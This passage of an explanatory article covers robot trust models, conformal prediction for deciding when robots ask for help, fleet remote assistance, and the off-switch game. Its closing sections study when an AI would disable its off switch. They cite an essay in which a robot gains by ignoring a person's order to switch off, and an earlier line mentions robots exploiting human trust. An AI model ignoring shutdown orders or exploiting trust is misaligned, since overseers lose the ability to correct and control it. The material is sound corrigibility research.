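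The algorithm cannot distinguish Chicken from the trust situation, because the trustor's payoffs are identical in both and the algorithm ignores the trustee's. In the familiar version of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The "trusting" action is to drive straight on, and the other driver "maintains trust" by swerving. The other driver gets 4 for swerving and 0 for crashing, so the trustor is relying more on the other driver's fear of crashing than on their goodwill.

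In *The Role of Trust and Relationships in Human-Robot Social Interaction*, Wagner (2009) found that the trust situations among 1,000 random payoff matrices were spread throughout interdependence theory's classification of social situations. He had expected them to occupy their own region. They didn't because the classification depends on both parties' payoffs, while the conditions for trust restrict only one party's.

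For robots, leaving the trustee's motives out of the test is probably the right choice. Game theorists usually require the trustee to be tempted to betray the trustor. The operator in the basement isn't tempted, because she also wants the mission to succeed. But she can still be wrong, and the robot runs the same risk whether she makes a mistake or deceives it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Wagner and Arkin call the game a borderline case and write that it would demand trust if F rose from 8 to 9 and the thresholds were ε₁ = 8 and ε₂ = 9.

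This is a mistake. With those numbers, conditions 2 (9 − 0 > 8) and 3 (12 − 4 < 9) hold, but condition 4 fails because it requires 9 > 12. No prisoner's dilemma can meet condition 4, which requires F > N₁, because betraying a cooperative partner always brings a higher reward than cooperating with one (N₁ > F). Raising F to 13 would satisfy the condition, but betrayal would then no longer bring the highest reward, so the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

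The claim may still rest on a sound intuition. If the trustee sees the trustor's move and answers betrayal with betrayal, the trustor can never collect the 12. It gets 4 if it doesn't trust, and 8 > 4 > 0 has the right pattern. The algorithm can't represent a trustee who reacts this way, because it compares F with both N₁ and N₂. *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework* proposes a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the coin entrustment game, to measure trust and cooperation separately.

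### Do people see trust in the same places?

In *Towards Robots that Trust*, Wagner and Robinette tested the conditions against people's judgements. They wrote short stories in which Alice or Bob decides whether to rely on the other when investing money, finding a way out or hiring someone. Each story gave the payoff of every combination of actions and then the character's decision. Participants said whether they agreed that the decision showed trust, and explained why. In pilot studies, words such as "invest" and "hire" had led some people to see trust regardless of the payoffs, so the final stories used vaguer phrases such as "perform an action".

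The team recruited 128 people online, and each judged 12 stories, which gave 1,536 judgements.

| Trustor's payoffs in the story | Trust, by the conditions? | Judgements | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the conditions | Yes | 640 | 93% |
| Are always the same | No | 192 | 83% |
| Depend only on the trustor, and trusting pays more | No | 128 | 78% |
| Depend only on the trustor, and not trusting pays more | No | 128 | 63% |
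| Depend only on the trustee, and are higher if the trustee fails | No | 128 | 70% |
| Depend only on the trustee, and are higher if the trustee comes through | No | 128 | 36% |
| Are highest after trusting a trustee who fails | No | 192 | 62% |

In the stories without trust, the conditions and the judgements agreed 66 per cent of the time. The correlation between the conditions and the judgements was 0.592, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. This correlation is high for research on human behaviour, and it hardly varied with the kind of story, the size of the stakes or the sex of the characters.

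Participants saw trust in about 895 judgements, and the conditions identified about 594 of these, or two-thirds. The exact share depends on the mix of stories, which Wagner and Robinette chose. A robot that used the test would miss many cases where people see trust, but it would seldom find trust where they see none.

Participants disagreed with the conditions most often about stories in which Alice's performance alone determines what Bob gets. Under the conditions, these stories involve no trust because Bob has no safe alternative. In nearly two-thirds of the judgements, however, participants decided that trust was present, and they wrote comments such as "Bob trusts Alice's performance." In other categories, some participants invented motives to explain an odd decision. One supposed that Bob accepted a slower result because he cared more about finishing correctly than quickly.

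The stories included every payoff, so the experiment tests whether the conditions match what people mean by "trust". A robot would have to find the payoffs before it could check the conditions.

### The maze

In a second experiment, 120 people had 60 seconds to escape from a simulated office building. Before starting, each chose whether to have a robot guide. Some faced a maze and were told that people typically survived with a good robot, typically died with a bad one, and survived about half the time alone. Others could see the exit straight ahead and were told that people typically survived whatever they chose. Half the robots guided well and half badly. Afterwards, participants said whether they had trusted the robot.

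Wagner and Robinette counted the conditions for trust as met when someone faced the difficult maze and chose the robot. Of the 50 participants who did so, 74 per cent reported trust, compared with 33 per cent of the other 70. The correlation between meeting the conditions and reporting trust was 0.406.

That figure combines the effect of the situation with the effect of turning down the robot. In total, 92 participants chose the robot, so the group of 70 consists of 42 who used it in the easy maze and 28 who turned it down. People who turn down a robot are unlikely to say they trusted it, whichever maze they face. If none of the 28 reported trust, then 23 of the 42 robot users in the easy maze did, or 55 per cent. The fair comparison would be between 74 and 55 per cent, and the correlation among robot users would be only about 0.2.

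The quality of the guidance made almost no difference to reported trust. Nine participants said they trusted a robot that had moved away from a visible exit and then stopped. Wagner and Robinette suspect that some people gave the answer they thought was polite. If so, a robot can't rely on asking people whether they trust it.

### Recognising that a person trusts the robot

*Developing Robots that Recognize when they are being Trusted* (Wagner, 2013) used the algorithm in the investor game, with the robot in the other role. In each round, an investor has four chips and gives some to the other player. Those chips triple in value, and the other player decides how many to return.

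Nao, a small humanoid robot, played the investor against ten partners, one per round. The first five dressed as doctors and always returned 4 chips. At first the robot invested all its chips and ended the round with 4, while its partner ended with 8. After learning how many chips the doctors returned, it invested only 2 and ended with 6, while its partner ended with 2.

The robot invested 2 chips with the next partner, who was dressed as a firefighter. The 2 chips became 6, and the partner returned them all, leaving the robot with 8 and the partner with none. The partner became the trustor by gambling that the robot would invest more in the next round.

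Wagner ran the game twice. In one run, the robot detected that the return differed from its prediction, applied the algorithm and concluded that the partner trusted it. It then gave its partners' payoffs the same weight as its own and invested all 4 chips. The remaining firefighters returned 6, so both sides ended each round with 6. In the other run, the robot did not use the algorithm and invested no more than before. The firefighters then returned less, and the game settled at 4 chips for the robot and 2 for its partner.

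The experiment shows that the software works from start to finish, but not that recognising trust helps a robot when it interacts with real people. The experimenter played all ten partners, in different costumes, and followed a script that rewarded the robot for reacting and punished it for not reacting. Wagner acknowledges that real players may behave differently.

The robot also became more generous only because Wagner had programmed it to respond to trust that way. A robot with other goals could use the same information against the person. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) considers a robot that models a person as trusting and ends up exploiting that trust.

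### Where the payoffs come from

The rules of the investor game set its payoffs, and Wagner and Robinette wrote the payoffs into their stories. A robot in a basement isn't given the payoffs, so it needs another way to get them. Wagner describes a program that builds the payoff matrix by identifying the other party, listing the actions open to each side, and looking up the payoff of each combination of actions. For example, an axe, a helmet and an oxygen tank suggest that the other party is a firefighter, who can fight the fire or rescue people.

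In simulation, the robot used its camera and microphone only to select which preset payoffs to use. It recognised the type of building from objects in its camera image and asked its partner aloud what their job was. The payoffs came from lists of actions that Wagner had put in an arbitrary order. With four actions, the lowest had a value of −2 and the highest 1, and the payoff of a combination was the sum of its two actions' values.

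The robot could also learn to sort people into types. After meeting seven simulated partners, it had grouped them into firefighters, police officers, medics and ordinary citizens, using the tool they carried to tell them apart. But it received these features as error-free spoken descriptions. In a laboratory test with a real robot and two ready-made types, the team saved 12 victims in six rounds when the robot used the types and 8 when it chose at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

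A language model might be able to suggest payoffs from a description of the scene. One way to test this would be to remove the payoffs from stories like Wagner and Robinette's and compare the model's estimates with people's.

A robot also has difficulty determining whether a person trusts it, because it needs the payoffs as that person sees them. Wagner and colleagues stress that decisions about trust depend on the risk the trustor perceives. Suppose an operator sends the robot down a long corridor without knowing that its battery is nearly empty. The robot's payoff matrix would show a large risk to her, while her own would show almost none. If the robot compared the two matrices, it could warn her.

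### Thresholds and units

Wagner and Arkin chose 6 for both thresholds arbitrarily and expect suitable values to vary between applications. With ε₂ at 4 or below, the algorithm would find no trust in what psychologists call the trust situation, because N₁ and N₂ differ by 4 there.

The result of the trust test also depends on the unit used to measure payoffs, although the robot's choice of action does not. When Wagner multiplied all the payoffs in a model by factors from 0.1 to 10, the robot's choice never changed, because the best action stayed the best. But if the trustor's payoffs in the trust fall were a tenth as large, F − B would be 1.2 and the algorithm would return false, even though the payoffs would describe the same fall. Engineers therefore have to choose a unit before they choose the thresholds. The chance of completing the mission is a good unit for the basement, because a threshold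 of 20 percentage points means the same thing in every room.

An example in Wagner's thesis shows how easily thresholds can become inconsistent. An investor has 50 units of money and invests all or half of it, and the invested money either doubles or is lost. Investing everything leaves her with 100 or 0, and investing half leaves her with 75 or 25. Wagner treats investing half as not requiring trust, but its outcomes differ by 50, so ε₂ must be above 50. He also finds trust when she starts with 25 units, where investing everything leaves her with 50 or 0, so ε₁ must be below 50. If the same thresholds apply to both cases, a difference of 50 counts as a risk for one option and as safe for another.

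Wagner also proposes a measure of how much trust a situation requires, which avoids some of the arbitrariness of a yes-or-no answer. It is the possible loss multiplied by the probability that the trustee fails:

(F − B) × (1 − p).

If the operator is wrong one time in ten, the measure for the basement robot is 80 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points, which is the average drop in its chance of success due to her errors. However, Wagner's procedure calculates the measure only for situations that pass the original test, so the thresholds still determine which situations count.

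### More options, and no safe option

Wagner and Arkin's conditions compare two actions, but most robots can choose from more than two. In the investor game, the robot can invest from 0 to 4 chips. If an engineer compares each investment with keeping all the chips, the amount that depends on the partner is 3, 6, 9 or 12 for investments of one, two, three or four chips. With ε₁ at 6, investing one or two chips involves no trust and investing three or four does. An additional option can also remove the need for trust. For example, the basement robot might drive halfway to the red shape, take a better picture and still have time for its sweep.

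The result also depends on which alternative the engineer puts in the matrix. Suppose the robot's alternative to driving to the shape is to search the opposite side of the room first. The chance of success is then 40 per cent if the operator is right, because the search wastes time, and 70 per cent if she is wrong. The difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of 20, so condition 3 fails and the algorithm returns false. Yet if the robot drove to the shape, it would be relying on her just as much as when the alternative was a full sweep.

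Wagner and Arkin call a situation "forced trust" when every action available to the trustor is a trusting one. For example, smoke might blind both the camera and the laser scanner, so the robot needs the operator's directions both to go forward and to get out. Condition 3 fails again, so the algorithm returns false. If the robot checked the operator's reliability only when the algorithm returned true, it would skip the check when it depended on her most.

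Condition 3 is justified when the robot is trying to work out what a person thinks, because someone who has no alternative reveals little about their trust by going along. Wagner and colleagues report that some participants in a maze experiment said they no longer trusted the guide robot but followed it anyway, because they thought bad guidance was better than none.

When the robot itself is the trustor, it needs to determine whether another party's mistake could harm the mission, which condition 2 already tests. It doesn't need to infer its own attitude. An engineer could therefore have the software report conditions 2 and 3 separately. If only condition 2 holds, the robot should still check how reliable the operator is and look for a safer option.

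## How a robot decides to ask for help

If an operator tells a robot to "check the red container" and it can see two, the robot has to guess or ask. Many robots run software that gives each possible action a probability, but these probabilities are often too high, so a rule such as "ask if the best action scores below 90 per cent" has no known error rate. Conformal prediction instead uses past cases to set the threshold.

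### A threshold from nineteen past cases

Suppose a language model lists four actions the operator might want and gives each a probability. Before the mission, an engineer ran the model on 19 similar instructions and recorded which action the operator wanted each time. She sets the threshold as follows.

1. For each past case, she calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model rated the right action as unlikely.
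2. She sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. For an error rate of 10 per cent, she takes the score in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. With n cases and an error rate ε, the position is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If exactly one action remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks for help.

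| Probabilities of the four actions | Actions kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | One | Acts |
| 0.48, 0.36, 0.12, 0.04 | Two | Asks which of the two |
| 0.28, 0.27, 0.25, 0.20 | None | Asks what to do |

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 past cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the robot keeps the right action with probability 18/20, or 90 per cent. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives the right action low probabilities in the past cases, which raises the threshold, so the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often.

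A lower error rate requires more past cases. A rate of 10 per cent requires at least 9, and a rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99. With fewer cases, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the robot has to keep every action.

### What the 90 per cent covers

The 90 per cent is an average over similar cases, so the robot may do much worse on some kinds. If half the instructions concern well-lit rooms and half smoky ones, the robot might keep the right action 99 per cent of the time in good light and only 81 per cent in smoke. The guarantee doesn't apply to the particular instruction the robot has just received.

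The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the sets of cases the engineer might have collected. With only 19 cases, there is about an 8 per cent chance that her threshold will keep the right action less than 80 per cent of the time, though this risk falls as she collects more.

When the robot acts without asking, it may be right less than 90 per cent of the time. Suppose it asks for help in 60 cases out of 100, and the right action is missing from its list in 10. All 10 could be among the 40 cases in which it acts alone, in which case a quarter of those actions would be wrong.

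Finally, the counting argument fails if the environment changes. If the engineer collected all 19 cases in clear air but the basement then fills with smoke, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It will probably be among the highest, and the true error rate could be anything.

### The first robots to use the method

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and its probability for each letter is the score for that option. The method scores letters instead of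 whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 cases and allowed for the chance that those cases were unrepresentative. To be 99 per cent confident of keeping the right action at least 85 per cent of the time, they would have to aim for about 89 per cent during calibration. They tested the method on two real robots.

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Completed without help | Help |
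|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Fetching and disposing of objects in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

Help made a large difference in both tasks, and the robots chose the right plan about as often as intended. But the kitchen robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks against a target of 85, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person gives the right answer.

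The robots also asked for help very often. A robot could meet any target by always asking, provided the person always answered correctly, so the guarantee is useful only if the robot asks few questions. A simpler rule, which adds options to the list until their probabilities reach a chosen total, needed help in 81 per cent of kitchen trials to plan equally well. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options labelled D and E regardless of their content, the plans were still right 87 per cent of the time, but the help rate rose to 86 per cent.

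### Why long tasks are harder

Errors compound over a long task. If a robot keeps the right action among its options 90 per cent of the time at each of ten independent decisions, it keeps the right action at all ten only 35 per cent of the time. The engineer could limit the chance of an error during the task to 10 per cent by allowing an error rate of 1 per cent for each decision. But she would then need at least 99 cases to set the threshold, and the robot would keep so many actions that it would constantly ask for help.

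The robot's actions also change what its camera records. If it turns into the wrong corridor, the camera shows places that were never part of the calibration, and the counting argument no longer applies.

Ren and colleagues deal with both problems by treating a whole run as one case. They score each calibration run by its worst step, where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. With 19 runs, the threshold would again be the 18th smallest score. If the right action passes the threshold at the worst step, it passes at every other step too, so the 90 per cent guarantee applies to the whole run.

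The calibration runs record what the robot sees when all its earlier actions were right. A new run follows the same pattern as long as the right action stays on the list and the person picks it. If the right action drops off the list, the run counts as one of the permitted 10 per cent, and what the robot sees afterwards doesn't affect the guarantee.

Calibrating the threshold on whole routes instead of individual steps makes the lists of actions longer. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested both methods on software that follows spoken-style directions through scanned buildings. For a navigation policy called DUET and a target of 90 per cent, a threshold calibrated on individual steps kept the right action on the list at 85 per cent of steps, and the list averaged 2.6 actions. A threshold calibrated on whole routes kept it on the list at 97 per cent of steps, but the list averaged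 6.7 actions.

Route length may explain less of the per-step threshold's shortfall than it appears to. The team calibrated both thresholds in buildings where the policies had trained and tested them in new ones, and the change of buildings alone could lower the figure. When they drew the calibration and test routes from the same pool, the whole-route threshold kept the right action at every step of a route almost exactly as often as intended. In the new buildings, it fell short of that stricter target in five of six comparisons.

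Feliren and colleagues also simulated asking for help. Without help, DUET reached its destination on 71 per cent of routes. When it asked whenever more than 15 actions remained, it asked at 6 per cent of steps and succeeded on 77 per cent of routes. When it asked whenever more than 8 remained, it asked at 32 per cent of steps and succeeded on 91 per cent of routes. A real robot would probably gain less, because the simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake, and the team chose the limits of 15 and 8 after seeing the test results. The guarantee doesn't cover these assisted routes, because asking changes where the agent goes.

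Another approach is to let the robot ask for help as it performs the whole task, and count the failures. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, test many thresholds for asking this way. They keep a threshold only if so few failures would be very unlikely were its true failure rate above the limit. From those, they choose the one that led to the fewest requests. Because the robot asks for help during these runs, the failure counts include any effect asking has on what it observes later.

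Trying many thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter test. Suppose the target is 80 per cent success, with 100 runs per threshold and a 5 per cent risk of approving a bad one. A single candidate could fail up to 13 runs and still pass, but if there were ten candidates, each could fail only 9. Testing ten candidates also takes 1,000 runs, whereas a conformal threshold needs only one set of recorded cases.

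### Help for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model outputs movements, so it has no short list of actions to choose from. Four recent studies use different signals to decide when such models, or similar learned policies, need help.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses a model that builds each movement from a series of codes, called tokens, and assigns each one a probability. A small network takes the model's uncertainty at each successive token and predicts whether the robot needs help. The team trained one version on labels for every step and another only on whether each run succeeded.

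In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) turn a robot's possible movements into a list of options. The robot samples ten movements and uses a learned world model to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words and assigns a probability to each description and to "none of the above". Conformal prediction then determines which options to keep. If several remain, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and demonstrate, and later learns from the correction.

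Some models produce movements without token probabilities. For these, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how familiar the model's internal state is. It attaches a random series of +1s and −1s to every moment of the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict them. These random labels average out in common situations but not in rare ones, so the network's output is close to zero when the situation is common and large when it is rare. The method then uses successful and failed runs to convert this measure into a probability of success.

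Liu and colleagues train a network to predict how much the robot's next movement will differ from the one an expert would make. The robot asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold.

| Study | Guarantee | Help rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karli and colleagues, trained on every step | None | Requests at 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones | Not measured with help |
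| Yuan and colleagues, cup task | Right response in at least 85% of cases | 6% of steps | 35% at first, 85% with questions and after learning from corrections |
| Huang and colleagues | None, but a calibrated probability of success | 10% of runs | 88.7% without help, 94.7% with it |
| Liu and colleagues, π₀-FAST model | Success rate at or above a chosen target | 49% of decisions | 62.8% without help, 72.0% with it |

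The help rates aren't directly comparable. If a robot asks for help once in a run of 100 steps, its help rate is 1 per cent when counted by step and 100 per cent when counted by run. The helpers also differed. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used another learned policy as the expert, while Yuan and colleagues had a person help.

The "right response" that Yuan and colleagues guarantee can be a request for help. On 20 ambiguous instructions about where to put a cup, their robot completed 65 per cent of tasks before it had learned from any corrections and correctly asked for a demonstration in another 25 per cent, so it responded correctly in 90 per cent of trials. After it learned from the corrections, it completed 80 per cent. An earlier system without calibration completed 50 per cent. The proof assumes that the world model's predictions are always right. The robot's success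 rate fell below 85 per cent in a task that required precise insertion, where those predictions were harder to make.

Huang and colleagues found that a few well-timed requests for help can help a robot succeed more often. In 300 simulated runs, briefly handing over control in 30 of them produced 18 more successes, while doing so in about as many runs chosen at random produced only about 3 more. However, the team chose the 30 runs after ranking complete recordings by their riskiest moment, and a robot in the middle of a task can't know how risky the rest of it will be. With help in 30 per cent of runs, the success rate was 92.0 per cent, lower than with help in 10 per cent, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

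Liu and colleagues also tested random requests for help. At a help rate of 49 per cent, random requests raised the success rate to 65.5 per cent, while well-chosen requests raised it to 72.0 per cent. Their robots met the success target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, but some targets were low. On the long tasks, the π₀-FAST robot asked for help at 66 per cent of decisions and still completed only 43 per cent of its tasks, against a target of 40 per cent.

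Thresholds that pass such a strict test should usually beat their targets by more than these did. With 200 calibration runs and a target of 80 per cent, for example, a threshold would need about 170 successes (85 per cent) to pass, even if it were the only candidate and the accepted risk were 5 per cent. In the three groups with that target, the π₀-FAST robot succeeded 83.2, 78.9 and 83.1 per cent of the time. This may be because the calibration runs were slightly easier than the later ones.

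### The dispute over conformal prediction

Karli and colleagues doubt that conformal prediction suits vision-language-action models. These models often fail gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from its object, and a single uncertainty figure for each step misses the pattern over time. They also point out that conformal prediction's guarantee no longer holds when objects or layouts change.

The classifier was compared with a conformal threshold on average uncertainty, set to miss at most 20 per cent of the steps where the robot needed help. In familiar conditions, the classifier agreed with human labels on 89 per cent of steps and the conformal threshold on 48 per cent.

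The conformal threshold caught 82 per cent of the steps that needed help, as intended, while the classifier caught 78 per cent. The threshold's accuracy was low because about two-thirds of its requests were false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit. The main weakness was therefore the signal the threshold used, rather than conformal prediction itself. An engineer could apply a conformal threshold to the output of the team's own classifier and probably get a guarantee with far fewer false alarms.

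With new objects and positions, the classifier caught only 43 per cent of the steps that needed help, while the conformal threshold caught 75 per cent. The classifier was still more accurate overall, but the conformal method would have been the better choice if missing a failure is much worse than asking an unnecessary question.

Later studies support the view that the choice of signal matters more than how the threshold is set. Yuan and colleagues improved their signal by having the vision-language model first list what the user might have meant. If someone asks for a block in the hole on the side of their "dominant hand", the model lists both left-handed and right-handed users before it rates the movements. With these probabilities, conformal prediction reached the 85 per cent target with fewer questions. When the model instead reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, the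 robot asked in nearly every case. Liu and colleagues applied their own threshold procedure to two signals, a learned one and the uncertainty of the model's action. With action uncertainty, the robot asked for help at 59 per cent of decisions and succeeded 70.2 per cent of the time. The learned signal gave better results with fewer requests.

None of these methods solves the problem of a changed environment. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses conformal prediction to limit how far a movement is likely to be from an expert's, but claims this only for conditions like those during calibration. For other conditions, it adds a separate monitor that can pause the robot when its internal state looks unusual, but the monitor has no guarantee. Liu and colleagues recalibrate with new runs after every update, because their robot adds each expert correction to a memory of examples, which changes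 its behaviour. Recalibrating accounts for changes the engineers make themselves, but not for changes during a mission, such as smoke appearing halfway through.

### What a question costs

If driving takes 70 of the basement robot's 100 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to look at an image and answer, the robot has time for three questions. If it makes ten decisions and asks for help with 58 per cent of them, as in the toy-food task, it needs about six answers and runs out of time. A conformal guarantee covers whether the right action is on the list but not whether the answer arrives before the deadline, so the engineer has to include the waiting time when she calculates the probability of success.

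Unnecessary questions also distract the operator. In real-time tests, Karli and colleagues' classifier interrupted about seven times in every ten successful runs when it was trained on every step, and about once in ten when it was trained only on outcomes. However, the version trained only on outcomes usually raised its first alarm later in runs that failed. An engineer choosing between them has to weigh interruptions against late warnings, and consider how likely the operator is to give a better answer than the robot.

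In a home, the owner may have to answer the robot's questions and also help calibrate it. Ren and colleagues suggest that a home robot could collect its calibration cases by asking its user what they meant. Labelling 400 cases took the team about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. Few owners would want to repeat that whenever they bought new furniture or the manufacturer updated the software.

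### When many robots ask at once

In large fleets, many robots share a small group of human helpers. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), these agents advise the cars but don't drive them, and about half work in the Philippines. The figures come from Senator Edward Markey's inquiry into seven companies. Markey's office (2026) argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver.

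With one agent for every 43 cars, an agent can attend to each car for at most about 2 per cent of the time, or 1.4 minutes an hour, if the whole fleet is on the road. Robots that needed an expert for half of their decisions, like the π₀-FAST robot in the study by Liu and colleagues, would need one helper for every two robots. The help rates in most of these studies are therefore far too high for a fleet staffed at this level.

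An average help rate also doesn't show the risk that many robots will need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco (Reuters, *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles*, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Mijares Torres, in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025), reported that some of Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride and disrupted traffic.

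Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, which led to a "concentrated spike" in requests. The requests became backlogged, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over.

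Waymo hasn't said how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, but a rough calculation shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 agents can give 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once every 20 minutes, 50 requests arrive each minute and the agents can keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask every 5 minutes, 200 arrive each minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A new request then takes more than four minutes to reach an agent, and the car may be blocking a junction while it waits.

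Tests on one robot at a time can't reveal this problem. A fleet operator would have to simulate events that affect many cars at once, such as power cuts, floods or a faulty software update, and give the cars something safe to do when no answer comes.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and is now "refining them to match our current scale". It is also sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. With that information, a car has better grounds for treating an unlit signal as a four-way stop, so it can ask for confirmation less often without taking more risk. If Waymo also lowers the confidence a car needs to proceed, some of the reduction in requests will come from accepting more errors. To separate the effect of better information from that of a lower threshold, its engineers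 would need to measure how often the cars decide correctly at dark signals without confirmation.

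## When a robot should defer to a human's decision

A robot that asks for help also has to decide whether to follow the answer. Most of the help-seeking studies treated the helper as right, but an operator watching a smoky video feed may be wrong more often than the robot. The robot can use Wagner and Arkin's conditions to determine whether it would be relying on the operator, but to decide whether it should, it has to compare deferring with acting on its own judgement and with doing nothing.

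Suppose driving to a red shape is worth +10 if the shape is the biohazard and −10 if it isn't, and the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that it is. Driving there has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. An operator who always knows the answer would approve the trip only if the shape is the biohazard, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

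### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the choice between acting and deferring in a general form. The robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain about the value U of its planned action to her. It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, which has value 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

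A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action only when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives the robot the better of U and 0 in every case, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

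The result holds only if the person's choice is linked to the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting could never be better than both acting and stopping.

It also depends on the game having only one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a game of 100 rounds in which a robot proposes an action worth −1 and the person tells it to switch off. Another action might be worth +1, so the robot does better by ignoring the order and proposing that action next. The essay suggests letting the person answer "wait" as well as "off". An order to switch off then implies that none of the robot's other options is worth taking either.

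### Human error and delay

Now suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the shape is the biohazard. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring to the human is better than acting alone as long as e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than it is. Deferring may be better even if the person is less accurate than the robot when the gain and loss are unequal.

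| Robot's confidence | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Value of acting | Defer if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5% |
| 95% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 | 34% |

The last row might describe an action that could break the container open. The operator can be wrong up to a third of the time and still be worth consulting, because she would prevent most of the rare but very damaging mistakes.

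Waiting for the operator also makes deferring less valuable. If the delay loses 1 point in the original example, deferring is worth 5 − 10e, so it is better than acting only if the operator's error rate, e, is below 0.3. If the delay loses 4 points, deferring is no better than acting even if the operator never makes a mistake.

A fixed error rate is a simplification, since people are more likely to notice a large mistake than a small one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which the person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth −1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's uncertainty about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

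Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π′(U) is how fast the probability of approval rises with the action's value, and a correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot is unsure and the person responds to what is at stake, and less when the robot strongly favors one choice and the person is likely to overrule it. In the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because there is no doubt about what the car should do and the toddler's choices are poor evidence of whether it is driving well.

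An engineer could make a robot defer more by programming it to be less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reduces the robot's value to its user, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the operator knows everything relevant. In a real basement, she may know what the container looks like, while only the robot knows that its left wheel is slipping. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when both parties have private information.

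In one example, an assistant program has code for deleting files. The program can detect whether the code is for an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system the computer has. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. Even though she is perfectly rational, she and the assistant do better if it runs old code without asking and defers only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

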